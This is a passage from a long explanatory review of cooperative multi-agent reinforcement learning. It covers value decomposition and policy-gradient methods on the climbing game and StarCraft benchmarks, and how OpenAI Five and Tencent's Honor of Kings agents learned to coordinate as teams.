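The sum runs over the agent's possible actions *a*′, and *πᵢ*(*a*′) is the probability that its policy gives to each. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the subtracted baseline introduces no bias because it doesn't depend on the action the agent actually took. COMA beat other methods with critics in early StarCraft tests. But in the wider comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues, it was among the weakest methods in most tasks, and its estimated advantages had very high variance.

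COMA doesn't solve the climbing game either. Suppose both players are still choosing at random, and player 1 plays A while player 2 plays B. The team gets −30. Player 1's baseline is its average payoff against B, which is −7.7, so its advantage is −22.3. Player 2's advantage, calculated the same way, is −23.7. Each player gets nearly the full blame for an outcome that either could have avoided, so player 1 learns to avoid A and player 2 learns to avoid B. Subtracting the baseline shifts the values of all an agent's actions equally when they are averaged over the partner's choices, so C still has the highest value.

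### Splitting the team's value among its members

Value decomposition trains a separate estimate *Qᵢ* for each agent from the shared reward. In value decomposition networks (VDN), the estimates add up to the team's value:

*Q*(team) = *Q₁* + *Q₂* + … + *Qₙ*.

Training calculates the error on the total and passes it back to each agent's network. In a match, each agent separately picks the action with its own highest *Qᵢ*. Because the total is the sum of these values, the agents' choices together form the joint action with the highest trained total.

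*QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a second neural network, the mixer, which can combine the agents' estimates differently depending on the full state of the game. The mixer must be monotonic, meaning that raising one agent's estimate never lowers the team's. This preserves VDN's useful property while allowing, for example, one agent's choice to matter more when a teammate is in danger. The mixer is needed only during training.

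*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes clear that monotonicity limits what a mixer can represent, because each agent's ranking of its own actions has to be the same whatever its teammates do. In the climbing game, player 1 should rank A above B when the partner plays A (11 against −30) and B above A when the partner plays B (7 against −30). No single ranking fits both cases, so no monotonic mixer can represent the payoff table, however large the network.

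The error can be large even in the simpler case of VDN. If the agents try all nine action pairs equally often, the sum with the smallest squared error gives (A, A) a value of −9.2 instead of its true 11, and (C, C) a value of 8.8 instead of its true 5.

*Weighted QMIX* (2020) offers a partial remedy by giving some errors less weight than others. In one version, an error counts in full when the mixer underestimates the value of a joint action, but is multiplied by a small factor when the mixer overestimates it. The mixer can then get the 11 right while greatly overestimating the −30s, which matters little if the agents never play those pairs of actions. *ReMIX* (2023) describes choosing the best weights as an open problem.

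### A critic that sees the whole game

Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) uses a simpler critic, a value function that sees the full state in training, as in Tencent's Honor of Kings system. An agent's advantage *A* is now the result of its action minus the value function's estimate, and the agent adjusts its policy to increase

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*).

Here *ρ* is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and *ε* is now a small limit on how far *ρ* can move from 1 and still count. Once *ρ* passes this limit in the direction given by the sign of *A*, changing it further brings no gain. The agents can therefore reuse a batch of experience several times without drifting too far from the behaviour that produced it. Smaller changes also make each agent's behaviour easier for its teammates to adapt to, which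 may explain part of the method's success.

The table gives average scores from Papoudakis and colleagues for the methods above and for two in which each agent learns independently. Independent PPO is MAPPO without the central critic. In the StarCraft task, a mixed team of ten units fights a battle. In the warehouse task, four robots must deliver shelves without blocking the aisles.

| Method | Climbing game, per round (best possible 11) | StarCraft battle | Warehouse |
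|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 7.8 | 13.7 | 0.7 |
| COMA | 7.4 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| VDN | 7.0 | 18.5 | 0.8 |
| QMIX | 7.0 | 18.4 | 0.3 |
| Independent PPO | 7.0 | 11.4 | 31.8 |
| MAPPO | 7.0 | 17.8 | 49.4 |

The central critic helps a lot when agents see only part of the environment, as in the battle and the warehouse. VDN and QMIX do well in the battle but fail in the warehouse, where rewards are rare, probably because the networks get too little signal to learn how to divide the value. The comparison somewhat favours the PPO methods, since Papoudakis and colleagues gave them and COMA ten times as many training steps to make up for using data less efficiently.

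The climbing game has only one state, so giving the critic access to the full state doesn't help. When the partner plays B, action A earns far less than expected, so MAPPO makes A less likely.

### Forgiving a teammate's mistakes

The methods that do reach 11 rate an action by the reward it could bring if the partner chooses the right action to match. If player 1 remembers only the best reward each action has brought, its estimates become 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C. Player 2 also ranks A first, so the two quickly find the best pair.

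This optimism fails when rewards are partly random. Palmer and colleagues discuss a version of the climbing game in which (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an agent that records only the best result values B at 14 and ranks it above A.

Optimism alone also fails when several conventions are equally good. In Claus and Boutilier's "penalty game", the team scores 10 for (A, A) or (C, C) and is penalised for mixing A and C. Agents that explored by assuming their partner would match them did badly, because each had two attractive actions and could not tell which the other would pick. When agents weighted that assumption by their partner's past behaviour, they reached a best pair every time.

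Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme, using a learning rate *α* when a reward is better than expected and a smaller rate *β* when it is worse. Against a random partner in the climbing game, with *β* a tenth of *α*, player 1's estimates settle at averages of about 6.7 for A, 4.8 for B and 4.2 for C. Player 2's settle at about 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4, so both players now prefer A. With *β* a fifth of *α*, player 2 would still prefer C. The right amount of optimism therefore depends on the payoffs, which the agents don't know in advance.

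In lenient learning, an agent ignores a disappointing result with probability 1 − exp(−*KT*), where *K* is a constant and *T* falls each time the agent takes the same action in the same situation. Early on, the agent ignores most bad results, since they probably reflect a teammate who is still exploring. Later it counts nearly every result, so its estimates approach the true averages, which helps protect it from being misled by lucky draws.

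This change is hard to time in a longer game. Palmer and colleagues built the climbing game into a small world where two firefighters must put out a fire, and each makes one choice it cannot undo. Lenient and hysteretic agents did well when they could see each other choose, but settled on worse plans when they could not. If they stayed forgiving, random rewards misled them, and if they stopped, relative overgeneralisation returned. A method that discarded whole episodes with rewards outside an expected range found the best plan in both layouts. The comparison suggests that visible actions can partly replace an agreement, because an agent that sees its partner hesitate can still avoid the −30 penalty.

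*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) modified MAPPO by setting every negative advantage to zero, so that a bad result no longer counts against the action that preceded it. The change takes about one line of code, and it raised the score in the climbing game from 175 to the maximum of 275. In the penalty game, the modified version scored the maximum of 250 at every penalty from 25 to 100, while ordinary MAPPO scored 50. Two methods designed to make agents explore more widely did no better than ordinary MAPPO in either game, so the agents' problem was not that they tried too few different actions.

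The method also did better than strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. The tasks included the cooking game Overcooked and simulated robots with a separate agent for each group of joints. In one kitchen, agents trained with a rival method learned to leave all deliveries to one cook, while the optimistic pair learned to circulate so that both could deliver. The method learns more slowly at the start, because the agents throw away information about what went badly, and it has the familiar weakness to random rewards. Zhao and colleagues left tests with random rewards to future work, a serious omission for anyone considering the method for card games.

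*CURO* (Shi and Liu, 2022) changes the task but keeps the learning rule the same. Agents first train on versions of the task with altered rewards, then transfer what they have learned to the original. This helped QMIX and two policy-gradient methods overcome severe relative overgeneralisation, but it requires a designer who can alter the rewards usefully.

### Aligning expectations without messages

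Another group of methods works on what teammates expect of each other. Ma (2022), in *Towards More Effective Multi-agent Coordination via Alignment*, describes a method known as ELIGN, which adds a reward for behaving as teammates would predict. Suppose two agents have to cover two goals. If the agent nearer to the left-hand goal reliably goes there, the other can plan on it and head right. Each agent trains a model *f* that predicts its next observation from its current observation *oᵢ* and action *aᵢ*. The extra reward is

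*r*(extra) = −(average over nearby teammates *j* of the distance between *i*'s actual next observation and *fⱼ*(*oᵢ*, *aᵢ*)).

It is highest when the predictions are exactly right. In decentralised training, an agent cannot access its teammates' models, so it uses its own instead.

Ma tested the method in simple navigation and pursuit games and in a football simulator, mainly against methods that reward curiosity, the search for surprising situations. ELIGN's agents coordinated better in cooperative and competitive tasks, including when they could see only part of the field. They also divided the goals more effectively, even with agents from separate training runs.

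The formula only loosely matches the idea behind it. The model is given the agent's action, so the reward measures whether the action's result was predictable, not whether a teammate would have expected the action. In the climbing game, where an agent's observations never change, the extra reward would be the same for every action. Predictability helps teammates choose between equally good conventions, but it gives them no reason to leave a poor one. Rewarding choices that teammates expect could make matters worse, because two players at (B, B) would earn the reward for staying there.

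More recent methods try to infer what teammates will do and let each agent choose how to respond. In *Think How Your Teammates Think* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), each agent reconstructs part of a teammate's view by shifting its own observation to the teammate's position. It predicts the teammate's action from this view and an estimate of the teammate's "belief", a set of numbers that summarises what the teammate is likely to do. During training, the agent corrects its predictions using the teammate's actual actions. It then gives weight only to teammates whose view it can reconstruct well and whose situation is relevant to its own decision.

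The method, called AIM, uses QMIX for the rest of its training. It was tested in StarCraft battles, particle games and football against baselines including plain QMIX and two methods whose agents exchange messages. AIM performed best or close to best in most scenarios. This is some evidence that inference can replace messages, at least between agents that trained together.

Tang, Luo and Cui (2026), in *Autonomous Partner Selection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to get agents to agree implicitly on who works with whom. During training, a network compares the agents' memories and lets each agent choose partners with similar experience, then combines the partners' observations. Each agent also learns to approximate this combination from its own observation alone, and uses the approximation in its place during a match. An additional training term keeps the agents from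 all developing the same preferences. The method outperformed QMIX, MAPPO and five other methods on a range of difficult StarCraft maps and football tasks.

In both methods, the agents learn about teammates who are learning alongside them, so the results don't show whether an agent could interpret an unfamiliar teammate's behavior. That ability requires training with unfamiliar partners.

### StarCraft benchmarks

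Most of this research measures progress on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, sees only what is near it and fights enemies that follow a fixed script. SMAC is an imperfect test of coordination. In one of the five battles that Papoudakis and colleagues used, the highest score of all nine algorithms went to independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns without regard for the others. A team can also learn to exploit weaknesses in the fixed script. Later versions randomise the units and starting positions (SMACv2) or vary the opponent's strategy (SMAC-Hard).

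The recent methods still compete on SMAC's harder maps, but a newer benchmark leaves much more room for improvement. In *HLSMAC*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed 12 StarCraft scenarios around classical Chinese stratagems, where fighting well is generally not enough to win. They ran 21 algorithms with default settings. In nearly 80% of the combinations of algorithm and scenario, the team never won a game, and in four scenarios no algorithm won at all. Current methods may be able to do better, since MAPPO was not tested and tuning might have raised some scores.

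In one scenario, 14 enemy units attack the team's base while its seven soldiers are too far away to save it. If the soldiers approach the enemy's base, the attackers turn back and arrive in scattered groups that the soldiers can beat. Of the 21 algorithms tested, dTAPE won every game, a second won 78%, a third won 1%, and the other 18, including QMIX, won none.

Across 12 scenarios, QMIX won 88% and 85% of games in two, 1% in a third and none in the other nine. Weighting its errors had mixed results. One weighted version won 83% of games in a scenario where QMIX never won, but the other won no games in a scenario where QMIX won 85%.

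A team can win most of its games in these scenarios without learning the intended plan. Hong and colleagues watched replays of an algorithm that won 93% of games in a scenario about a hidden, indirect attack, and found that it wasn't using that attack. In another scenario, skilled human players trap the enemy by lowering a barrier once and raising it once. The learned teams usually lowered and raised it hundreds of times in a game, with no clear purpose.

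## How did OpenAI's Dota 2 agents learn to act as a team?

OpenAI Five used almost none of the methods that researchers have designed to help agents cooperate. Its heroes learned by ordinary proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the update rule behind MAPPO, with no mixer to divide up the team's value and no counterfactual baselines. In its account of the 2019 match against the world champions, OpenAI reported that it had needed scale rather than the more sophisticated algorithms it had expected to need. The winning version had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself in ten months.

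Practice on that scale doesn't guarantee teamwork, since agents can spend a long time practising a poor joint strategy. But all five heroes ran the same network and saw nearly the same things, which made coordination easier than in most team games. The designers also adjusted the rewards, once to make the heroes share and once to keep them apart.

### Five copies of one network

A long short-term memory (LSTM), a component that carries information from one step to the next, contains 84% of the network's parameters. During a game, five copies of the network run side by side, one for each hero. Their parameters are identical, but each copy has its own memory and receives an extra input that identifies its hero. This avoids the failure of shared policies in the rock-paper-scissors example.

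Sharing a network helps heroes predict what their teammates will do. Suppose that attacking a tower is worthwhile only if at least three heroes join in. Each hero has the same network as its teammates and receives nearly all the same inputs, so in principle it has enough information to predict whether they will join. Training also updates all the copies together, so no hero keeps using an old policy after its teammates have switched to a new one.

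In 20% of training games, the current team played against an older version of itself. Every ten iterations of training, OpenAI added the current version to a pool of past opponents and gave it a score. The score fell whenever the current team beat that version, so training more often used opponents that were still hard to beat. Berner and colleagues used these opponents to prevent "strategy collapse", in which agents forget how to handle anything except the latest style of play. Each hero therefore faced a range of opposing policies, but its teammates always used the same policy it did. Its teammates' heroes varied, because each training game drew heroes at random from a set of 17, which can form 6,188 different teams of five.

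OpenAI's agents shared vision, so no hero had to report an enemy it had spotted. Human teammates also share vision, but each has to click around the map to look at the parts their team can see, while the agents received everything at once. Each agent's inputs also included which way its allies were facing, whether they were attacking or using an ability, and where they were teleporting, so a hero teleporting to the top lane didn't have to tell its teammates.

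Each copy of the policy still drew its action at random, independently of the others, so if the policy gave two targets equal probability, the heroes could split between them. In Dota 2 this is usually a small problem, because a hero can see what its teammates did and switch targets a fraction of a second later. It would matter more for a decision that a hero can't take back, such as using an ability that then takes minutes to recharge.

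### Did the agents communicate?

When OpenAI announced the system in June 2018, it wrote that there was no explicit communication channel between the heroes' networks. In a blog post about the announcement, Irpan (2018) was surprised that the five networks each decided for themselves, having expected each agent to at least receive the others' actions at every step. In April 2019, GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* still described the agents as unable to communicate with each other.

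By then the network had changed. OpenAI's diagram of 6 June 2018 shows no connection between the five copies of the network. The diagram of 6 August 2018 adds the cross-hero pool, a "max-pool across players" that takes in 512 of 2,048 internal values. The final network also had this pool.

In the final version, each copy turns its observations into a long list of numbers. For each position in the first quarter of the list, all five copies receive the largest of their five numbers. If the copies have 0.1, 0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0 in some position, they all continue with 0.9. Training could lead a copy to produce a high number when, say, its hero's path is blocked, and lead the others to respond to it. The copies don't share the other three-quarters of the list or their memory, which comes after this step.

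A hero's previous action is one of the few inputs that its teammates don't receive, so the pool can give them information about it. This is close to what Irpan had expected to find. The pool can't include information about a hero's next action, because the copies pool their numbers before they choose one.

The pool may also have replaced information that every copy once had. In the June diagram, the inputs include each unit's distance from all the allied heroes, but in the August diagram they include only its distance from the hero that the copy controls.

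OpenAI's June 2018 agents did not communicate with each other, but the later agents that beat the world champions could. They sent no chat messages or map signals, but they had a channel between their networks, which human players do not have, and could learn what to send through it. Nobody knows how much they used it. Berner and colleagues did not test the network without the inputs that differ between heroes, and they suggest that these inputs may not be needed.

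The June system is the best evidence that good teamwork didn't depend on the pool. It won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team in a restricted version of Dota 2. The professional commentator Blitz, who had played against it, said it felt "like five selfless players that know a good general strategy". But even this system had shared vision, so it can't show how well the agents would have cooperated with separate views of the game.

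### Team spirit

OpenAI's main tool for making the heroes act selflessly was the reward. Let *ρᵢ* be the reward that hero *i* earns for itself and *ρ̄* the average over the five heroes. The hero then receives

*rᵢ* = (1 − *τ*)*ρᵢ* + *τρ̄*,

where *τ* is the team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, so that the average is 2:

| Team spirit | Hero that earned 10 | Each of the other four |
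|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The total is always 10, so team spirit only changes who receives the reward, but this has a large effect on which actions benefit a hero. Suppose an action earns a hero *g* and reduces its four teammates' combined reward by *c*, before rewards are shared. The hero's own reward then changes by (1 − *τ*)*g* + *τ*(*g* − *c*)/5, which is positive whenever *c* is less than *g*(5 − 4*τ*)/*τ*. With a team spirit of 0.3, the hero still gains when its teammates lose 12 times what it earns. At 0.8, it gains as long as they lose less than 2.25 times what it earns. A team spirit of 1 is the only setting at which every action that benefits the hero also benefits the team.

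OpenAI nevertheless started with a low team spirit, because shared rewards make it harder to tell which agent's actions earned them. In the run that produced the winning team, OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.

Berner and colleagues compared several fixed values of team spirit in early training. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. On their scale, an agent that acts at random rates 0, a simple scripted program about 105, and the version that beat the world champions 254. A team spirit of 0 was best for reaching ratings up to about 125, but 0.5 was the fastest for reaching 150 and 175.

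This supports starting with low team spirit and then raising it, but is weak evidence about how high to raise it, because even 175 is far below professional level. Berner and colleagues hypothesise that 1 would be best late in training, since it rewards what the team is trying to achieve. They did not test this, and their second full-scale run, Rerun, suggests that reaching 1 may not matter much. Rerun trained a new network from scratch on the final version of the game. Its team spirit started at 0.3 and began rising to 0.8 after 13 days. They planned to raise it to 1, but Rerun matched OpenAI Five's skill before getting there, and eventually won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. This shows that a team can reach this level without fully shared rewards, but not that 0.8 is better than 1, because much of Rerun's advantage probably came from avoiding ten months of changes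 to the rules and the network.

Low team spirit may have made it harder for agents to learn with one item, the Divine Rapier. This powerful weapon falls to the ground when its owner dies, and anyone can pick it up, including an enemy. When Rerun's agents began to use it, their skill dropped, and banning it let them improve again. The original agents had no such problem, but they got the item only after team spirit had reached 1. Berner and colleagues think that such a valuable item passing between players may have made individual rewards too erratic to learn from.

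### What the shared reward left out

Full team spirit gives the heroes the same reward, but that reward only approximates the goal of winning. OpenAI's designers wrote the list of rewards at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game. Destroying one of the outermost towers earns every hero 2.25, and a hero who dies loses 1. Heroes grow so much stronger during a game that later events would otherwise dominate learning, so every reward except the one for winning shrinks by 40% for each ten minutes played. The enemy team's average reward is also subtracted from each hero's, which stops the two teams from raising their rewards together.

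OpenAI found by accident that the agents' win rate could rise even when their reward barely changed. Early in the project, OpenAI had varied team spirit from game to game and given the agents its value as an input. It soon dropped this, but 128 leftover parameters stayed in the network. Much later, a team member found that setting them all to zero made the network win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. The total reward was about the same, which is probably why training had never made the change.

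In another experiment, OpenAI rewarded agents only for winning, so teammates had identical rewards from the start. These agents learned much more slowly than those given detailed rewards, but they still learned to beat the scripted program consistently, reaching a rating of 155. They played the opening less well but coordinated fights late in the game, which shows that the agents could learn some teamwork without the detailed rewards.

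### Five heroes in one lane

At one stage, the agents moved as a group of five in a single lane and fought anyone they met. This earned more reward in the short term, but the team lost the gold and experience available in the other two lanes. Berner and colleagues describe this as a large local minimum, meaning a strategy that small changes only make worse. A single hero that left would have weakened the group in the next fight, much as a player who tries A alone in the climbing game gets −30.

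OpenAI responded by assigning every hero at random to one or more lanes at the start of each training game and penalising the hero for leaving them, until a randomly chosen time in the game. The penalty was 0.15 per second, so a minute in the wrong lane subtracted 9 from the hero's reward before any pooling. That was as much as the reward for 1,500 gold and nearly twice the reward for winning. The heroes had to split up, which gave them experience of what the other lanes were worth.

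The agents learned to use the whole map, and eventually moved heroes between areas much more often than human teams do. In a Reddit question session, a member of the OpenAI team said the biggest surprise was how easily the agents learned skills that looked hard, such as moving heroes around the map early in the game, which means giving up some reward at first.

The penalty may have made little difference. When Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without lane assignments, they found little benefit and concluded that the assignments may not have been necessary. They don't explain why, but other changes may have already dealt with the problem. Over the original run, for instance, OpenAI extended the period over which agents counted future rewards from one minute to 14, and an agent that looks further ahead has more reason to attend to neglected lanes.

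### Signs of a joint plan

To find out what the heroes were planning, Berner and colleagues attached small extra networks to each copy's memory and trained them to predict whether that copy's hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. This training didn't alter the policy, so it didn't affect how the heroes played.

In several attacks during the first game against the world champions, predictions made from the heroes' memories correctly indicated that all five would take part. In a few other cases, the predictions left out one or two heroes, and the recording shows those heroes busy elsewhere on the map. The predictions also changed with events, rising for two heroes when they began attacking a tower and falling to zero when enemies chased them away. In the question session, an OpenAI researcher said that the agents seemed to commit to particular towers 60 to 90 seconds ahead.

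The five separate memories therefore held compatible plans, even though the heroes had no way to discuss them. This doesn't prove that each hero was predicting the others, because copies of one network with nearly the same inputs could arrive at matching plans by assessing the situation in the same way.

The agents also changed how they divided gold as they trained. In June 2018, they gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, which human teams usually put last. Later they concentrated resources in their strongest heroes, as human teams do. This change fits the rise in team spirit. When team spirit is 1, a hero loses no reward by leaving gold to a teammate, so the agents can give it to whichever hero will use it best. But the agents improved in many other ways over the same period, and Berner and colleagues don't say what caused the change.

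Hand-written rules handled some of the sharing. A script chose which items each hero bought and controlled the courier, a unit that carries items to the whole team. Another rule decided who should pay for items that benefit everyone, such as wards, which reveal parts of the map. In human teams the poorest players traditionally buy these items, so the rule used the network's predictions of how rich each hero would end up. Human teams have to settle these matters among themselves. Because rules settled them for OpenAI Five, its record doesn't show whether its agents could have learned to do so.

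### The results and their limits

OpenAI Five's results against strong teams improved quickly:

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
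| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

Some of the early results depended on special conditions. According to OpenAI's report on the match of 5 August 2018, the agents lost only the game in which the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for them. Before that game began, the system estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%. Until that month, each hero also had its own invulnerable courier, whereas a team in the normal game shares one that can be killed. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that the extra couriers kept delivering healing items, so the heroes could attack constantly without going home to recover. The agents' constant group attacks were therefore partly a product of the rules. They had trained with a single courier for only six days when they lost to the professionals in late August, although OpenAI did not blame the losses on the change.

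The win over OG is impressive, but it consisted of only two games. Irpan noted that OG, who had won the world championship the previous August, ranked only about 11th in the world by the time of the match. One of its players, N0tail, thought OG would win at least one game in five, and would win reliably after 50 games, once the team had learned the agents' weaknesses. The agents also had an advantage because both teams had to pick from the 17 heroes that OpenAI Five supported, while professionals normally choose from more than 100. OpenAI had tried to expand the pool to 25, but in the time available the agents only reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the new heroes.

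A public event called Arena let far more people look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five. From 18 to 21 April 2019, it played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times, and one of those teams won ten games. OpenAI counted abandoned games as wins, and these made up 3,140 of the 7,215 victories. Without them, the win rate is still 99.0%.

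The 99.4% win rate applies only to the competitive games, though press reports sometimes apply it to a much larger number. GamesBeat, for example, gives it as the win rate for 42,729 "cooperative and competitive" matches. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reproduces OpenAI's count, which includes 35,466 cooperative games, in which people played alongside the agents. Adding the competitive games gives 42,723, almost exactly GamesBeat's figure.

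None of these results separates teamwork from individual skill. The agents reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than a typical person, and never had to search the screen for information. A team of such players could win many fights with only moderate coordination. To measure how much coordination helped, OpenAI would have had to weaken it while leaving each hero's skill intact, for example by mixing heroes from OpenAI Five and Rerun in one team, but Berner and colleagues report no such test.

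A similar match with a newer system may still happen. In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a 2026 match between Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, and the best human team at League of Legends, a game much like Dota 2. The reigning world champions, T1, replied that they were ready, according to lolnow.gg's *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the “best human team”* (2025). Under the proposed terms, described in TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok*, Grok would have to play from live images of the game with human-like limits on its reactions, which would remove two of the advantages OpenAI Five had. The match does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026. It would show more about teamwork if five copies of Grok each controlled one character than if a single copy controlled all five, because a single copy would have no teammates to coordinate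 with.

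## How do Honor of Kings agents divide the work of a team?

OpenAI Five had no separate component for deciding where on the map each hero should go. But Tencent, which publishes Honor of Kings, began by using records of human games to teach its agents where to go. The agents' choice of location then guided the details of their play.

### Where to go and how to fight

Macro-strategy is the choice of where to go and what to contest, such as whether to head for the dragon or defend the top lane. Micromanagement is the second-by-second control of a hero's movement, attacks and abilities. A hero on the wrong side of the map may take many seconds to get back, so teammates need to agree on macro-strategy in advance more than on small movements.

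Agents can reach this agreement without messages if they predict the same destination. If human teams nearly always go to the dragon in a certain situation, five agents that have learned from those teams and each pick the most likely destination will all go there. This is less reliable when human teams differ in where they go. If half of them go to the dragon and half attack the top turret, and each agent picks at random in the same proportions, all five end up in the same place only one time in 16. Always picking the more common destination would help, but when the two are almost equally common, small differences between the agents' estimates could still lead them to different places.

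### Agents that exchanged predictions

In 2018, Wu and colleagues published a hierarchical macro-strategy model that made two predictions. Its "phase" layer predicted which of 14 major targets, such as a turret, the dragon or the enemy base, to attack next. Its "attention" layer predicted which map region the hero should go to. A recording doesn't show what a player intended, so the researchers used where the player next attacked as the correct answer. They trained the model on about 300,000 games from professional competition and training.

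During a match, the agents share predictions of where they will attack next. The recordings contained no such predictions, so in training the researchers gave each agent the regions where its teammates actually attacked next. Because the agents trained with perfect knowledge of where their teammates were going, they may have learned to rely too much on the predictions they received in matches.

Experts judged 83% of openings reasonable when teams used the exchange, compared with 22% when they didn't. An exchange probably helps most at the start, because the state of the game then gives few clues about who should go where. Teams with the exchange also won 25 of 40 games against teams without it, though chance could explain a lead of that size.

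The agents won 48% of games against 250 human teams with an average rank in the top 1%. Both sides picked heroes as in a normal ranked match, and the game limited how fast the agents could issue commands. The agents chose targets well but were weaker in group fights. They destroyed 2.5 more turrets than the humans in the first ten minutes, then lost that lead.

### JueWu-SL and its matches against people

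Ye and colleagues trained JueWu-SL on human games using supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. It learned both macro-strategy and micromanagement. It predicted which of 576 map regions a hero would go to, and a nearby position to take up before attacking, such as a bush to hide in. It used both predictions to choose its actions. A version without them won 31 of 100 games against the full system.

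The developers trained a separate network for each hero on about 120,000 games by top players. The five agents on a team did not learn by playing together, and they exchanged no predictions during a match. They could coordinate because they all saw much of the same game and had each learned their part from human teams with broadly similar habits. This is fairly good evidence that a common convention can let teammates coordinate without messages or joint practice.

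In November 2018, JueWu-SL played ten games against highly ranked players from Sichuan province who often played as a team. It won the first four and lost the next two. In those two losses, the humans invaded its jungle early, attacked turrets in the middle lane and then stayed close together. The agents did not learn during matches, so they could not adapt on their own. The developers retrained them on more examples of fights in their home jungle, and within a week the agents won the last four games. The record of eight wins and two losses therefore combines results from two versions of the system.

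On 22 December 2018, JueWu-SL also beat a team of two former professionals and three well-known players in a single 13-minute game, broadcast live. Each side made 12 kills, but the agents destroyed six turrets to the humans' four.

### Why the number of line-ups matters

A line-up is the set of heroes on both sides. With a pool of 12 heroes, one team can choose its five in 792 ways. The other team can then choose from the remaining seven in 21 ways, which makes 792 × 21 = 16,632 line-ups. The number grows very quickly with the pool:

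| Heroes in the pool | Possible sets of four allies for one hero | Line-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 330 | 16,632 |
| 17 | 1,820 | 4.9 million |
| 40 | 82,251 | 214 billion |
| 102 | 4.1 million | 5.4 × 10¹⁵ |

Each agent has to adapt its play to its four allies. In the most common arrangement among human players, a marksman, a mage and a warrior take one lane each, an assassin collects resources in the jungle, and a support hero helps the others. If the team has a second support hero instead of a mage, one hero has to take over the mage's lane and its gold, and the others have to leave that gold alone. No agent can practise with every combination of heroes, so each must learn to divide the work sensibly in teams it has never seen.

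### From fixed teams to a 40-hero pool

Tencent's 2020 system used self-play to train one network for every hero. Like OpenAI Five, it chose actions directly, without a separate prediction of destinations. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that training on random line-ups from a pool of 40 heroes was very slow. After 480 hours, the agents were still 400 Elo points below the developers' target. (Elo is a rating system in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of games.) The developers therefore used a curriculum, which starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones:

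1. They divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten. Within a group, the same five heroes always played against the other five, so every hero had constant teammates. This took 144 hours and produced four "teacher" networks.
2. They trained a single "student" network to reproduce the teachers' action probabilities and value estimates, a process called distillation. The student played the games, and the teachers' outputs in the same situations served as the correct answers. This took 48 hours.
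3. The student continued with self-play on random line-ups for another 144 hours.

After distillation, each hero had experience with only one of its 82,251 possible sets of allies. In the last step, it had to adapt the habits it had learned with those allies to work with any set.

The developers also split the value function into five "heads", which separately estimated future rewards from farming, kills and deaths, damage, attacks on buildings, and winning. The system then took a weighted sum of these estimates. This improved the agents' play but did not solve credit assignment within the team, because the heads divided the reward by type rather than by teammate.

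The developers used Monte Carlo tree search for the draft, in which the two sides take turns picking heroes. The search explores possible sequences of picks and concentrates on the promising ones. A network trained on 30 million matches between the agents estimated each complete line-up's chance of winning, so the draft favoured teams that suited the agents' own way of cooperating. Teams drafted this way won an average of 68% of matches against teams drafted by picking the heroes with the highest win rates. *Which Heroes to Pick?* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2020) extended the approach to a series of matches in which a team may draft each hero only once, so a strong hero picked in one match is unavailable in later ones.

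Between February and April 2020, the agents won 40 of their 42 matches against professionals. The professionals could pick their best heroes from the pool of 40 and try any strategy, and the rules were otherwise unchanged. In the first five days of May, the agents won 627,280 of 642,047 public matches, or 97.7%. Only top-ranked players could enter, but the rank was for individual play, so the result is weaker evidence of how the agents would do against practised teams.

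The agents seldom opened the game as human teams usually do, with a marksman, a mage and a warrior in separate lanes. A professional coach called their allocation of resources "a bit weird but effective". After trying some of this approach, the coach's team gained slightly more gold and experience during parts of the game.

### Different plans for different teams

Self-play agents of this kind followed much the same plan whatever their line-up. They collected resources first, then fought and attacked buildings. In *Learning Diverse Policies in MOBA Games via Macro-Goals*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2021) attributed this sameness to the single hand-written reward. They pointed out that opponents can exploit a fixed plan, citing a team that repeatedly beat OpenAI Five by avoiding fights and pushing the outer lanes.

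Their method went back to human games, but only for macro-strategy. A network learned from the top 1% of players to predict a "macro-goal", which describes where to be in about 30 seconds and what resources to have by then. During self-play, the agents received goals drawn at random from these predictions, and an extra reward for getting closer to them:

*r*(goal) = |*f*(*s*) − *g*| − |*f*(*s*′) − *g*|.

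Here *g* is the goal, *f*(*s*) describes the current location and resources, and *f*(*s*′) describes them one step later. If the distance to the goal falls from 5 to 4, the extra reward is 1. The agents still had to learn how to move and fight. Drawing goals at random adds variety, but teammates need goals that fit together. If each agent drew its goal separately from two equally likely plans, the team could split up, as in the dragon example.

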